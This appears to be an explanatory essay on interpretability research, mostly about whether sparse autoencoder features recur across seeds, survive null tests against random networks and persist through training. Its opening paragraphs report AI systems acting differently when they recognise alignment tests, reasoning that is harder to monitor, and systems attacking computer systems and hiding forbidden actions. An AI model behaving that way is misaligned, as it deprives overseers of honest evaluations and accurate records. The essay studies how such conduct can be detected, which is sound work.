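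Google DeepMind's team announced its change of approach in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, but that partial understanding had already proved useful. Its main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had misbehaved in 0% of alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers steered the model away from that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

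The DeepMind team was also disappointed with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to improve reconstruction for a given number of active latents, but could not say what a better score meant for understanding a model. It learned more from trying SAEs on practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built from a few latents to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team now measures progress on such tasks. It does not rule out reaching the more ambitious goal with more time, but Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

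Anthropic's reasons have more to do with urgency. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but had shifted over the previous year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

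### The case for a complete account

Elhage and colleagues, in a 2021 passage that testingthewaters quotes, compared reverse-engineering a model to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped to use this approach to explain known safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps even anticipate problems in future models. An investigation that starts from an incident cannot anticipate those future problems, because it can begin only after the incident has happened.

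*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that practical tests will also distort the research. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, and the results must compete with methods that ignore the internals. Projects will continue if they outperform those methods, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The essay calls natural language autoencoders a failure on both counts, since nobody can trace a description to a particular part of the activation and the verbalizer may invent the thoughts it is meant to monitor. That seems too harsh, because the autoencoders helped researchers find faulty training data, though the researchers had to confirm the finding by searching the data itself.

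One reader of DeepMind's announcement objected that important discoveries rarely come from planning for impact, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. They may both be right about the history of science, in which case whether to plan research for impact depends on how soon the results are needed.

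Cammarata disputes that a full account is out of reach. On this view, researchers can study the model's own neurons directly, using AI agents to run experiments at scale. If that is right, DeepMind's disappointment with SAEs is evidence against that method but little evidence that a full account is impossible.

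## Does the same method find the same features twice?

An SAE starts from random weights set by a seed. If a language model has one true set of features and the SAE finds it, a second SAE trained from a different seed should end up with the same latents. Researchers can run this test on any model because it doesn't require knowing the true features.

### Comparing two dictionaries

The latents in a dictionary have no fixed order. Latent 500 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in the next, so researchers compare directions instead of positions. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most studies count two latents as a match if their similarity is at least 0.7, which means that matching latents can point in quite different directions, up to about 46 degrees apart. Still, a similarity of 0.7 is far higher than chance would produce,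 because two random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream nearly always have a similarity between −0.1 and 0.1.

Two latents in one dictionary can have the same nearest neighbour in the other, as in this example:

| | Latent B1 | Latent B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Latent A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Latents A1 and A2 are both most similar to B1. A one-to-one matching gives each latent a different partner so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Here it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because that pairing totals 1.6 and the other totals 1.0.

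Each latent has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which writes it into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the encoder and decoder directions separately. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same latent and both similarities were at least 0.7.

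### From two runs to 96

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would have no match in the other eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Some latents must therefore recur far more reliably than others.

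Unmatched latents can still be easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored about 87% on detection. The latent paired with it in the second run had a similarity of 0.10, so a researcher who had trained only the second SAE would probably have missed this feature.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and compared the latents of one run with those of the other 95. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but latents varied widely. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%.

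The unstable latents mattered little to the model's output. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of removing groups of stable and unstable latents from the reconstruction. Unstable latents are active less than half as often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable latents still did much more harm to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

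The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. Their descriptions mentioned a substring 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. A typical unstable latent responded to words beginning with "Tor", while a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar phrases. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

This is reassuring for anyone who wants to explain a model's ordinary behaviour, but less so for someone looking for a rare, dangerous feature, because it would also be active on few tokens and would hardly affect the average loss.

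### Why 30% and 75% do not conflict

Both figures are the average share of one run's latents that have a match in another run, but the experiments differed in almost every other way.

| | Result of 30% | Result of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | MLP layer | Residual stream |
| Latents per SAE | 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Directions that must match | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
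| Partners | One-to-one | Any latent in the other run |

Whether features are matched one-to-one explains little of the gap, since both groups also tried the other rule and got nearly the same result. The model, the dictionary size and the extra requirement on the encoder are more likely causes.

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less, but Gerasimov and colleagues did not find this consistently. When they increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of a Pythia model but fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. The repeatability of one SAE is therefore a poor guide to that of another.

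The type of SAE matters too. These are Gerasimov and colleagues' results for three types with similar numbers of active latents:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The oldest design is the most repeatable, but it leaves the most variance unexplained. Combining runs may avoid this trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several TopK SAEs, removed duplicates, kept the latents that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents.

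### More data and closer neighbours

Longer training makes features more stable, up to a point. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell as Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million tokens, but it levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion.

SAEs need much less training data to reconstruct activations well than to learn a repeatable dictionary. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents met the strict standard that Paulo and Belrose used. The share rose to 17% with 25 million tokens and 29% with 50 million.

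With the smallest amount of data, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of latents, even though few were close matches. This agreement is weak evidence by itself that paired latents represent the same feature. In another SAE, a latent for medical topics was paired with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights, so the runs probably shared a seed. If so, the 29% shows the effect of more data, and a new seed might lower it. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about the first Gemma Scope collection, whose SAEs all started from the same seed. Another group had matched latents across layers in that collection, which might not have worked as well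 with different seeds.

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single run which latents would recur in others. They found that crowded latents tended to be more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that every run would have to find the isolated latents but could divide up a crowded region in many ways. They measured crowding as a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, choosing the more crowded one correctly identified the stable latent about 82% of the time. Choosing the one that was active more often was right 61% of the time, and a combination of six measurements reached 87%.

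A latent in a crowded region might pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, so Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents were active on the same tokens. The typical correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second best, so the matches seem genuine. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that every run has to represent, but have not tested this explanation.

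The number of active latents (k) had a larger effect. In Pythia 70M, the share of latents that recurred in all three runs fell from 64% at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. Most latents in the k = 256 dictionaries were never active, but even among the active ones only about 16% recurred. Paulo and Belrose also found that repeatability falls as k rises, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

### Larger dictionaries give different features

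Changing the dictionary size can alter the features even more than changing the seed. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger one. For example, Bricken and colleagues' base64 latent split into latents for letters, digits and encoded text.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary size is the right one. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature in the set can be broken into simpler ones. They argue that small dictionaries are incomplete and that the latents in large ones are often not atomic.

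To test completeness, researchers compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 768 and 1,536 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. In the larger SAE, 657 latents had no close match in the smaller one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding these latents to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. Adding the other latents generally made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice, so the researchers had to remove the smaller SAE's matching latents first.

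They use coloured shapes to illustrate the problem with large dictionaries. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents and use two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents could learn one for every combination and would need only one active latent per coloured shape. The larger dictionary would be sparser, but it would replace the model's real features with combinations, just as g replaced "French" and "question" in the earlier example.

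Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It represented each of the first SAE's 49,152 latents as a sum of about four directions from a dictionary of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

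However, these sums explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The language model also may not build "Einstein" out of these parts, since a direction can be a sum of others without being computed from them. The comparison of dictionary sizes is stronger evidence, because it shows that the list of features depends on the size the researcher chose. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task.

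### Features that need more than one direction

Another possibility is that some features cannot be represented by a single direction, so each run has to split them up and may do so differently. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around a similar one.

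A point on a circle needs two coordinates:

position = (cos θ, sin θ)

These two numbers might just be two ordinary features, so Engels and colleagues define when a group of numbers counts as one feature. It must be impossible to split the group into two parts that vary independently, even after rotating and shifting the axes. It must also be impossible to split it into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could fail the first condition, because knowing one may not help us predict the other. A set of dog breeds, each with its own direction, would fail the second. A circle meets both conditions, because on any choice of axes the first coordinate limits the second to two possible values, and both coordinates are usually non-zero.

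Engels and colleagues found the circles with SAEs. They grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shape of the result. An SAE tends to use a whole group of latents for one circle because it is trained to activate few latents at a time. A few latents could cover the plane, but several would have to be active at once. With many latents spaced around the circle, each point can be approximated well with only one active latent.

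Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle, and an SAE covers the circle with six latents, 60 degrees apart, with one active at a time. Nothing determines where on the circle the latents should go, so a second run could place them 30 degrees further round and reconstruct the activations just as well. Neighbouring latents from the two runs would have a similarity of 0.87 and count as matches, yet each would be active on only half of its match's arc. With three latents per run, the two sets could be 60 degrees apart. The highest similarity would then be 0.5, so no latent would have a match, even though both runs had found the same circle.

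Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend this argument to other curved shapes, or manifolds. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one:

- **Capture.** The same few latents are active everywhere on the shape, and their strengths give the position.
- **Shattering.** Each latent covers its own small region, and latents for different regions are rarely active together.
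- **Dilution.** Many latents with overlapping regions are active at once, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and mostly found dilution. When the model processed calendar years, some latents were active for years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Someone looking at just one of these latents could easily miss that the model had arranged the years along a curve. The researchers conclude that different seeds may give different but equally valid descriptions of the same shape.

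Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents fit this account. Few of them recurred individually, but together they occupied a region of activation space that did recur. The region's main directions in one run described the unstable latents of another run nearly as well as its own. Similarly, in artificial data, features confined to a shared plane rarely recurred individually, but the plane did. The region in GPT-2 was large, however, with an effective dimension around 60% of the residual stream's, compared with 80% for the stable latents, so finding it twice is much weaker evidence than finding the same circle twice. The researchers also caution that some unstable latents may have other causes.

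Even the best-known circle may not be a continuous feature. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a smooth curve through Llama 3.1 8B's representations of the seven days of the week and moved an activation along it at an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. The change was smoother at a late layer, perhaps because late layers represent the model's next word more than the day.

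The space between Monday and Tuesday might represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues found that early times shifted the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy" shifted the activation about as much as adding a time. Gupta and colleagues also gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for the day along the curve. This hardly changed the predicted hour, but moving the activation in a separate direction, off the curve, changed it by one to two hours.

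Seven separate states, one for each day of the week, have an obvious division into one latent per day, so different runs could agree on it. Runs could place latents anywhere only if activations filled the gaps between states. That may be true of years or temperatures, but researchers would need to check this for each shape.

### The same dictionary with different latents active

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and equally good reconstructions but use different latents for the same activation. So finding the same directions in both dictionaries, the test used so far, is not enough to show that two runs agree.

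A version of their proof works in a plane. Let a dictionary contain four directions:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.8, 0.6), d₄ = (0.6, 0.8)

The activation (1.4, 1.4) equals both 1.4d₁ + 1.4d₂ and d₃ + d₄. Each sum is exact and uses two latents. One encoder could use d₁ and d₂ while another uses d₃ and d₄, so researchers reading the active latents would describe the same token in two different ways.

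A classical condition, the restricted isometry property, rules this out. If D is the dictionary and z is the list of strengths, it requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with only a few active entries, where δ is a small number. In words, any small group of latents must be nearly perpendicular, so that the activation they produce is about as long as the list of their strengths. The example fails badly. Subtracting one description from the other gives z = (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1), for which ‖z‖² is 5.92 but Dz is zero.

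Nobody can check the condition for every group of latents in a real SAE, because even one with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time has more than 10⁹⁶ groups. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for pairs of activation patterns that occur. They prove that if the reconstruction error is low and the patterns are varied enough, two runs that meet this weaker condition will have nearly the same dictionary and strengths. When they later checked the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker, they found that their original assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

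They then made three changes to a TopK SAE. They allowed latents to have negative strengths, so that the dictionary would not need separate latents for opposite directions. They also added a penalty that pushes latents active together towards being perpendicular, and replaced the one-step encoder with a five-step one. On artificial data, the full version was almost perfectly repeatable. The results on Pythia 160M, with each row adding one change, were mixed:

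| SAE | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of active latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| With negative strengths | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| With the five-step encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

The overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. With 40 active latents in each run, 0.40 means the two runs have about 23 in common, and 0.63 means about 31. Allowing negative strengths alone produced most of the gain. The full version had the lowest error but was slightly less repeatable than the ordinary SAE. Negative strengths may also make latents harder to interpret, because a latent that can be positive or negative, like a gated neuron, may need a separate description for each sign.

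### Repeating a mistake

Nelson and colleagues regard repeatability as a minimum requirement, because two runs that propose different mechanisms cannot both be right. Bhalla and colleagues would allow an exception when the runs have divided the same shape in different ways. Which view applies depends on what a researcher claims, because two different sets of latents can both describe a circle correctly but cannot both be the model's only basic units.

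Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the features are correct either. The loss favours the spurious "French question" feature g whatever the seed, so g could appear in all 96 runs and count as perfectly stable. The high repeatability of ReLU SAEs is therefore no evidence that they are more accurate, since their sparsity penalty could be causing the same error in every run.

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same language model and the same text, in the same order, for every run. Lim and colleagues think the shared text order made their latents easier to match. Some of the agreement between runs may come from the shared text or the design of the SAE rather than from anything the language model learned.

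## Did training create the features, or did the data and the method?

A null test can show whether a method's results depend on anything the language model learned. Researchers apply the method to a system that has learned nothing and check whether the results get worse. If they don't, the results on a trained model are not evidence that it learned anything.

The best-known null test comes from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 places contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 50 will pass.

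*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a randomly weighted version of BERT, an early language model. Some of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, and a simple probe trained on them did better than guessing.

Correcting for the number of tests removes lucky correlations, but not effects in a random network that are truly above chance. Even random activations depend on the words in the text, and a word like "awful" suggests a bad review, so a probe can do fairly well on a network that was never trained. The fair comparison is therefore with a random network rather than with guessing. Li and colleagues made this comparison by running their Othello probes on an untrained copy of the model.

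### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the null test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer.

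| Version | Weights in the layers | Embeddings | Fuzzing score in the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | High |
| Before training | Random | Random | Close to trained |
| Randomised | Random, on the same scale as the trained ones | Random | Close to trained |
| Randomised except embeddings | Random, on the same scale as the trained ones | Trained | Close to trained |
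| Noise control | Trained | New random numbers each time a token occurs | Near chance |

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents and then tested the descriptions. In the smallest models, the descriptions scored noticeably lower for the random versions than for the trained one, consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. But the gap narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest the results overlapped. The SAEs also reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as the trained network's.

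The latents from random networks look like ordinary SAE latents. One responded to the word "small", another to "trainers", and a third to "Stark", whether in "Starkville" or "Tony Stark".

The noise control is the most informative version because its scores fall to chance even though its layers are fully trained. High scores therefore depended more on each token always having the same input vector than on whether the layers had learned anything.

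### Why random layers keep the structure of text

Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few feature directions f_j with strengths a_j, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix W:

Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂) + … + a_m(Wf_m)

Multiplying by W changes the features' directions but preserves their strengths. If f₁ represents the word "small", Wf₁ is present on exactly the same tokens, and an SAE could find it in the output. A real layer also contains non-linear functions, so this holds only approximately. When Heap and colleagues passed three features, compressed into two numbers, through a small random MLP, the output still had the same kind of structure. The residual stream also helps, because each layer adds to a running total that still includes the token's original embedding many layers later.

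Random layers may also make activations sparser. Heap and colleagues fed a random MLP either artificial data with a few features active at a time or plain noise. SAEs needed far fewer active latents to describe the structured data than the noise, but this difference almost disappeared in the MLP's outputs. They found some support for both explanations and left open which matters more.

Latents from a random network can detect real properties of the text. The latent for "small" correctly detects that word, but its clear description does not show that the model learned it.

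### Beyond single tokens

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the first token's share of the latent's total activity, p₂ is the second's, and so on. With base-2 logarithms, a latent that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in deeper layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, so most of the random models' latents remained tied to one or a few tokens.

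High entropy doesn't prove learning by itself, because the noise control had the highest entropy. Its latents responded to a jumble of tokens that no description could capture. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Such latents are good evidence that training contributed something. A latent that responds only to a single token, such as "small", is ambiguous, since a trained network may do something useful with that token that a random one doesn't.

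### SAEs that are not allowed to learn everything

Another null test keeps the trained language model and stops part of the SAE from learning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this alongside an experiment on artificial data. Their main SAEs had 73,728 latents and used activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds:

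- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, while the encoder learns when the latent should be active.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder.** The directions that detect the latents stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

In the main results, the restricted SAEs scored about as well as the full ones, which looks bad for SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Sparse probing tests how well the single most relevant latent identifies a concept such as a person's profession. In causal editing, researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and the model should then place Paris in Japan but still associate it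 with French.

These interpretability and editing scores come from the restricted SAE with a soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score of 0.69 comes from the one with a frozen decoder. (The main text gives the soft-frozen interpretability score as 0.88.) The frozen-decoder SAE scored only 0.55 on editing, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.66 on probing. No restricted SAE matched the full SAE on every measure, and all of them reconstructed the activations less well than it did.

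### How random is "soft-frozen"?

A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If s is a latent's starting direction, training can move the latent as far as

d = 0.8s + 0.6t

where t is any direction perpendicular to s. Training chooses t freely, and Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions to choose from. In a space that large, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in size. A soft-frozen latent can reach 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to its start, which is some 29 times as much. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that a random start almost never lies within 0.8 of a given feature, so the latent can't point straight at it. That is true, but the latent can still lean heavily towards it.

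The researchers also tried stricter limits. The table compares them with the full SAE and with a decoder that cannot move at all.

| Minimum similarity with the start | Largest angle | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (full SAE) | – | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
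| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Explained variance falls steadily as the directions lose their freedom, and causal editing drops most when they can't move at all. So a good part of the soft-frozen SAE's success on editing depends on what its directions learned. (The frozen decoder reached 0.69 on probing only when the researchers drew its random directions to match the overall spread of real activations.)

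Probing shows no such trend. The probing and interpretability scores both depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Every SAE in the table had a trainable encoder. For these two scores, the frozen encoder is the more demanding null. It scored 0.64 on probing, and only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the main comparisons from three seeds, on two more layers and with a second type of SAE. The full SAE was better by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The editing scores on the two additional layers are not very informative, because nearly every SAE, trained or restricted, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. The score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about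 0.5.

The repeatability of latents across training runs is another reason to think that full SAEs learn more than soft-frozen ones. If two soft-frozen latents start in unrelated directions and both move as far towards the same feature as the limit allows, their similarity is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the 0.7 that counts as a match. But about half the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs reappeared in nearly every run, so those latents must have moved much further from their random starts.

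### How noisy are the benchmarks?

The probing and editing tests come from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits six of SAEBench's measures, partly by scoring the same SAE five times and changing only the test's random seed, to find how much two scores must differ for the difference to be meaningful.

For probing with one latent, the smallest reliable difference was 0.035, slightly more than the 0.03 gap between 0.69 and 0.72. For automated interpretability it was 0.016, so a gap of 0.03 is probably real. For causal editing it was 0.004, but that figure covers only the noise in scoring. When Korznikov and colleagues retrained their full SAE from new seeds, its editing score varied by about 0.05.

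Two of the measures failed outright. Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. Researchers remove the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most important to one category and checks that probes for other categories still work. When researchers remove 500 latents at a time, both scores fall as an SAE trains, so an untrained SAE would score higher than a trained one. The audit also used artificial data, for which researchers can build a perfect dictionary. That dictionary scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

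The remaining measures can separate very different SAEs but often have trouble separating similar ones. The audit compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained from three seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On probing with one latent, a different variant scored best for each seed. A newer version of the probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, was the most reliable.

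A noisy test can make a restricted SAE look as good as a full one, so a tie between them doesn't prove they are equally good. The tie still undercuts many published claims that one SAE design finds better features than another, since those claims often rest on differences no larger than the noise.

### Induction heads

Null tests mostly compare averages, and an average doesn't show which features training created. Researchers can look for individual examples by examining checkpoints from training. If a feature is absent at the start, appears during training and is still there at the end, training must have produced it.

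The classic example is the induction head. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which carries information between tokens. Suppose a story mentions "Zora Quill" and later repeats "Zora". A head in an earlier layer copies information about the first "Zora" to the position of the next token, "Quill". At the second "Zora", the induction head finds that position and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next. This works even for a name that never appeared in the training data.

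Olsson and colleagues reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads appear abruptly early in training, just as models get much better at using earlier text to predict later text. This is strong evidence that the heads are learned, since random layers would be unlikely to contain two heads that work together in this way. But the researchers knew what pattern to look for, which isn't the case for most features.

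### Following features through training

Crosscoders allow a wider search because one dictionary can cover many checkpoints. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, from step 0 (before training) to the final step, 143,000. Each latent has a separate direction for every checkpoint. If the latent doesn't help to rebuild the activations at a checkpoint, the sparsity penalty shrinks its direction there to almost nothing, so the direction's length tracks how strongly the feature is present. The length at step 0 can be used to test whether the feature was present before training.

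Ge and colleagues found two main patterns. Some features were present in the random network, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then gradually faded. These included features for specific tokens, the kind Heap and colleagues found in random networks. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the model was mainly learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which.

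Features that respond to the previous token formed at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features and features that depend on the wider context mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features, the more complex ones tended to peak later, though the correlation was modest (0.31). Cammarata's neurons respond to more kinds of text as training continues, which also suggests that simple detectors come first.

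Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked at one skill, making verbs agree with their subjects. Pythia 1B went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. The researchers estimated how much each latent contributed to the right answer at three checkpoints, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total. These are some of the results:

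| What the latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| "man", usually as a noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

The first two rows show the general trend, in which a detector for a grammatical category replaces one for a word ending. The last row is odd because the latent matters early, hardly at all in the middle, and again at the end. Another latent may have served the same function for a while, or the estimate may be unreliable. Each share compares a latent only with itself, so 0.99 doesn't mean that prepositions matter more than plural nouns.

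### How many features persist?

Most of the features that formed during training lasted. Ge and colleagues found that most were present in over 60% of the checkpoints. Sixty percent is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from that step or later.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, report much more turnover. They trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and linked latents that were active on the same tokens. The rate at which new features appeared fell about 40-fold over the first 1% of training. In the smaller model, 43% of the most broadly active quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the most narrowly active quarter.

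The two methods have opposite biases. A crosscoder uses one set of strengths for all checkpoints, which favors features that last. Separate SAEs can miss a feature that the model still has. If each new SAE had a 75% chance of finding any given feature again, only 24% of features would appear to survive the five comparisons between step 1,000 and the end (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24), even in a model that had stopped changing. Narrow latents are probably missed most often, since latents that are rarely active are also less likely to recur across seeds. The true rate of turnover is probably between the two methods' estimates.

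Stecher and colleagues selected about 50 especially persistent features in each model. Removing them all from the smaller model's SAEs raised its prediction loss by 0.90. Removing a similar number of broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.57, though the margins of error overlap. The difference was clearer in the larger model, where the loss rose by 0.52 and 0.14 respectively.

About a third of these persistent features were already weakly active by chance before training began. Training strengthened them, so whether it created them has no clear-cut answer. What the features responded to was largely settled by step 1,000, but their directions changed a great deal and kept moving for most of the remaining training. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) used another method and also found that directions settled later. A researcher who compared only directions could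 therefore mistake an old feature for a new one.

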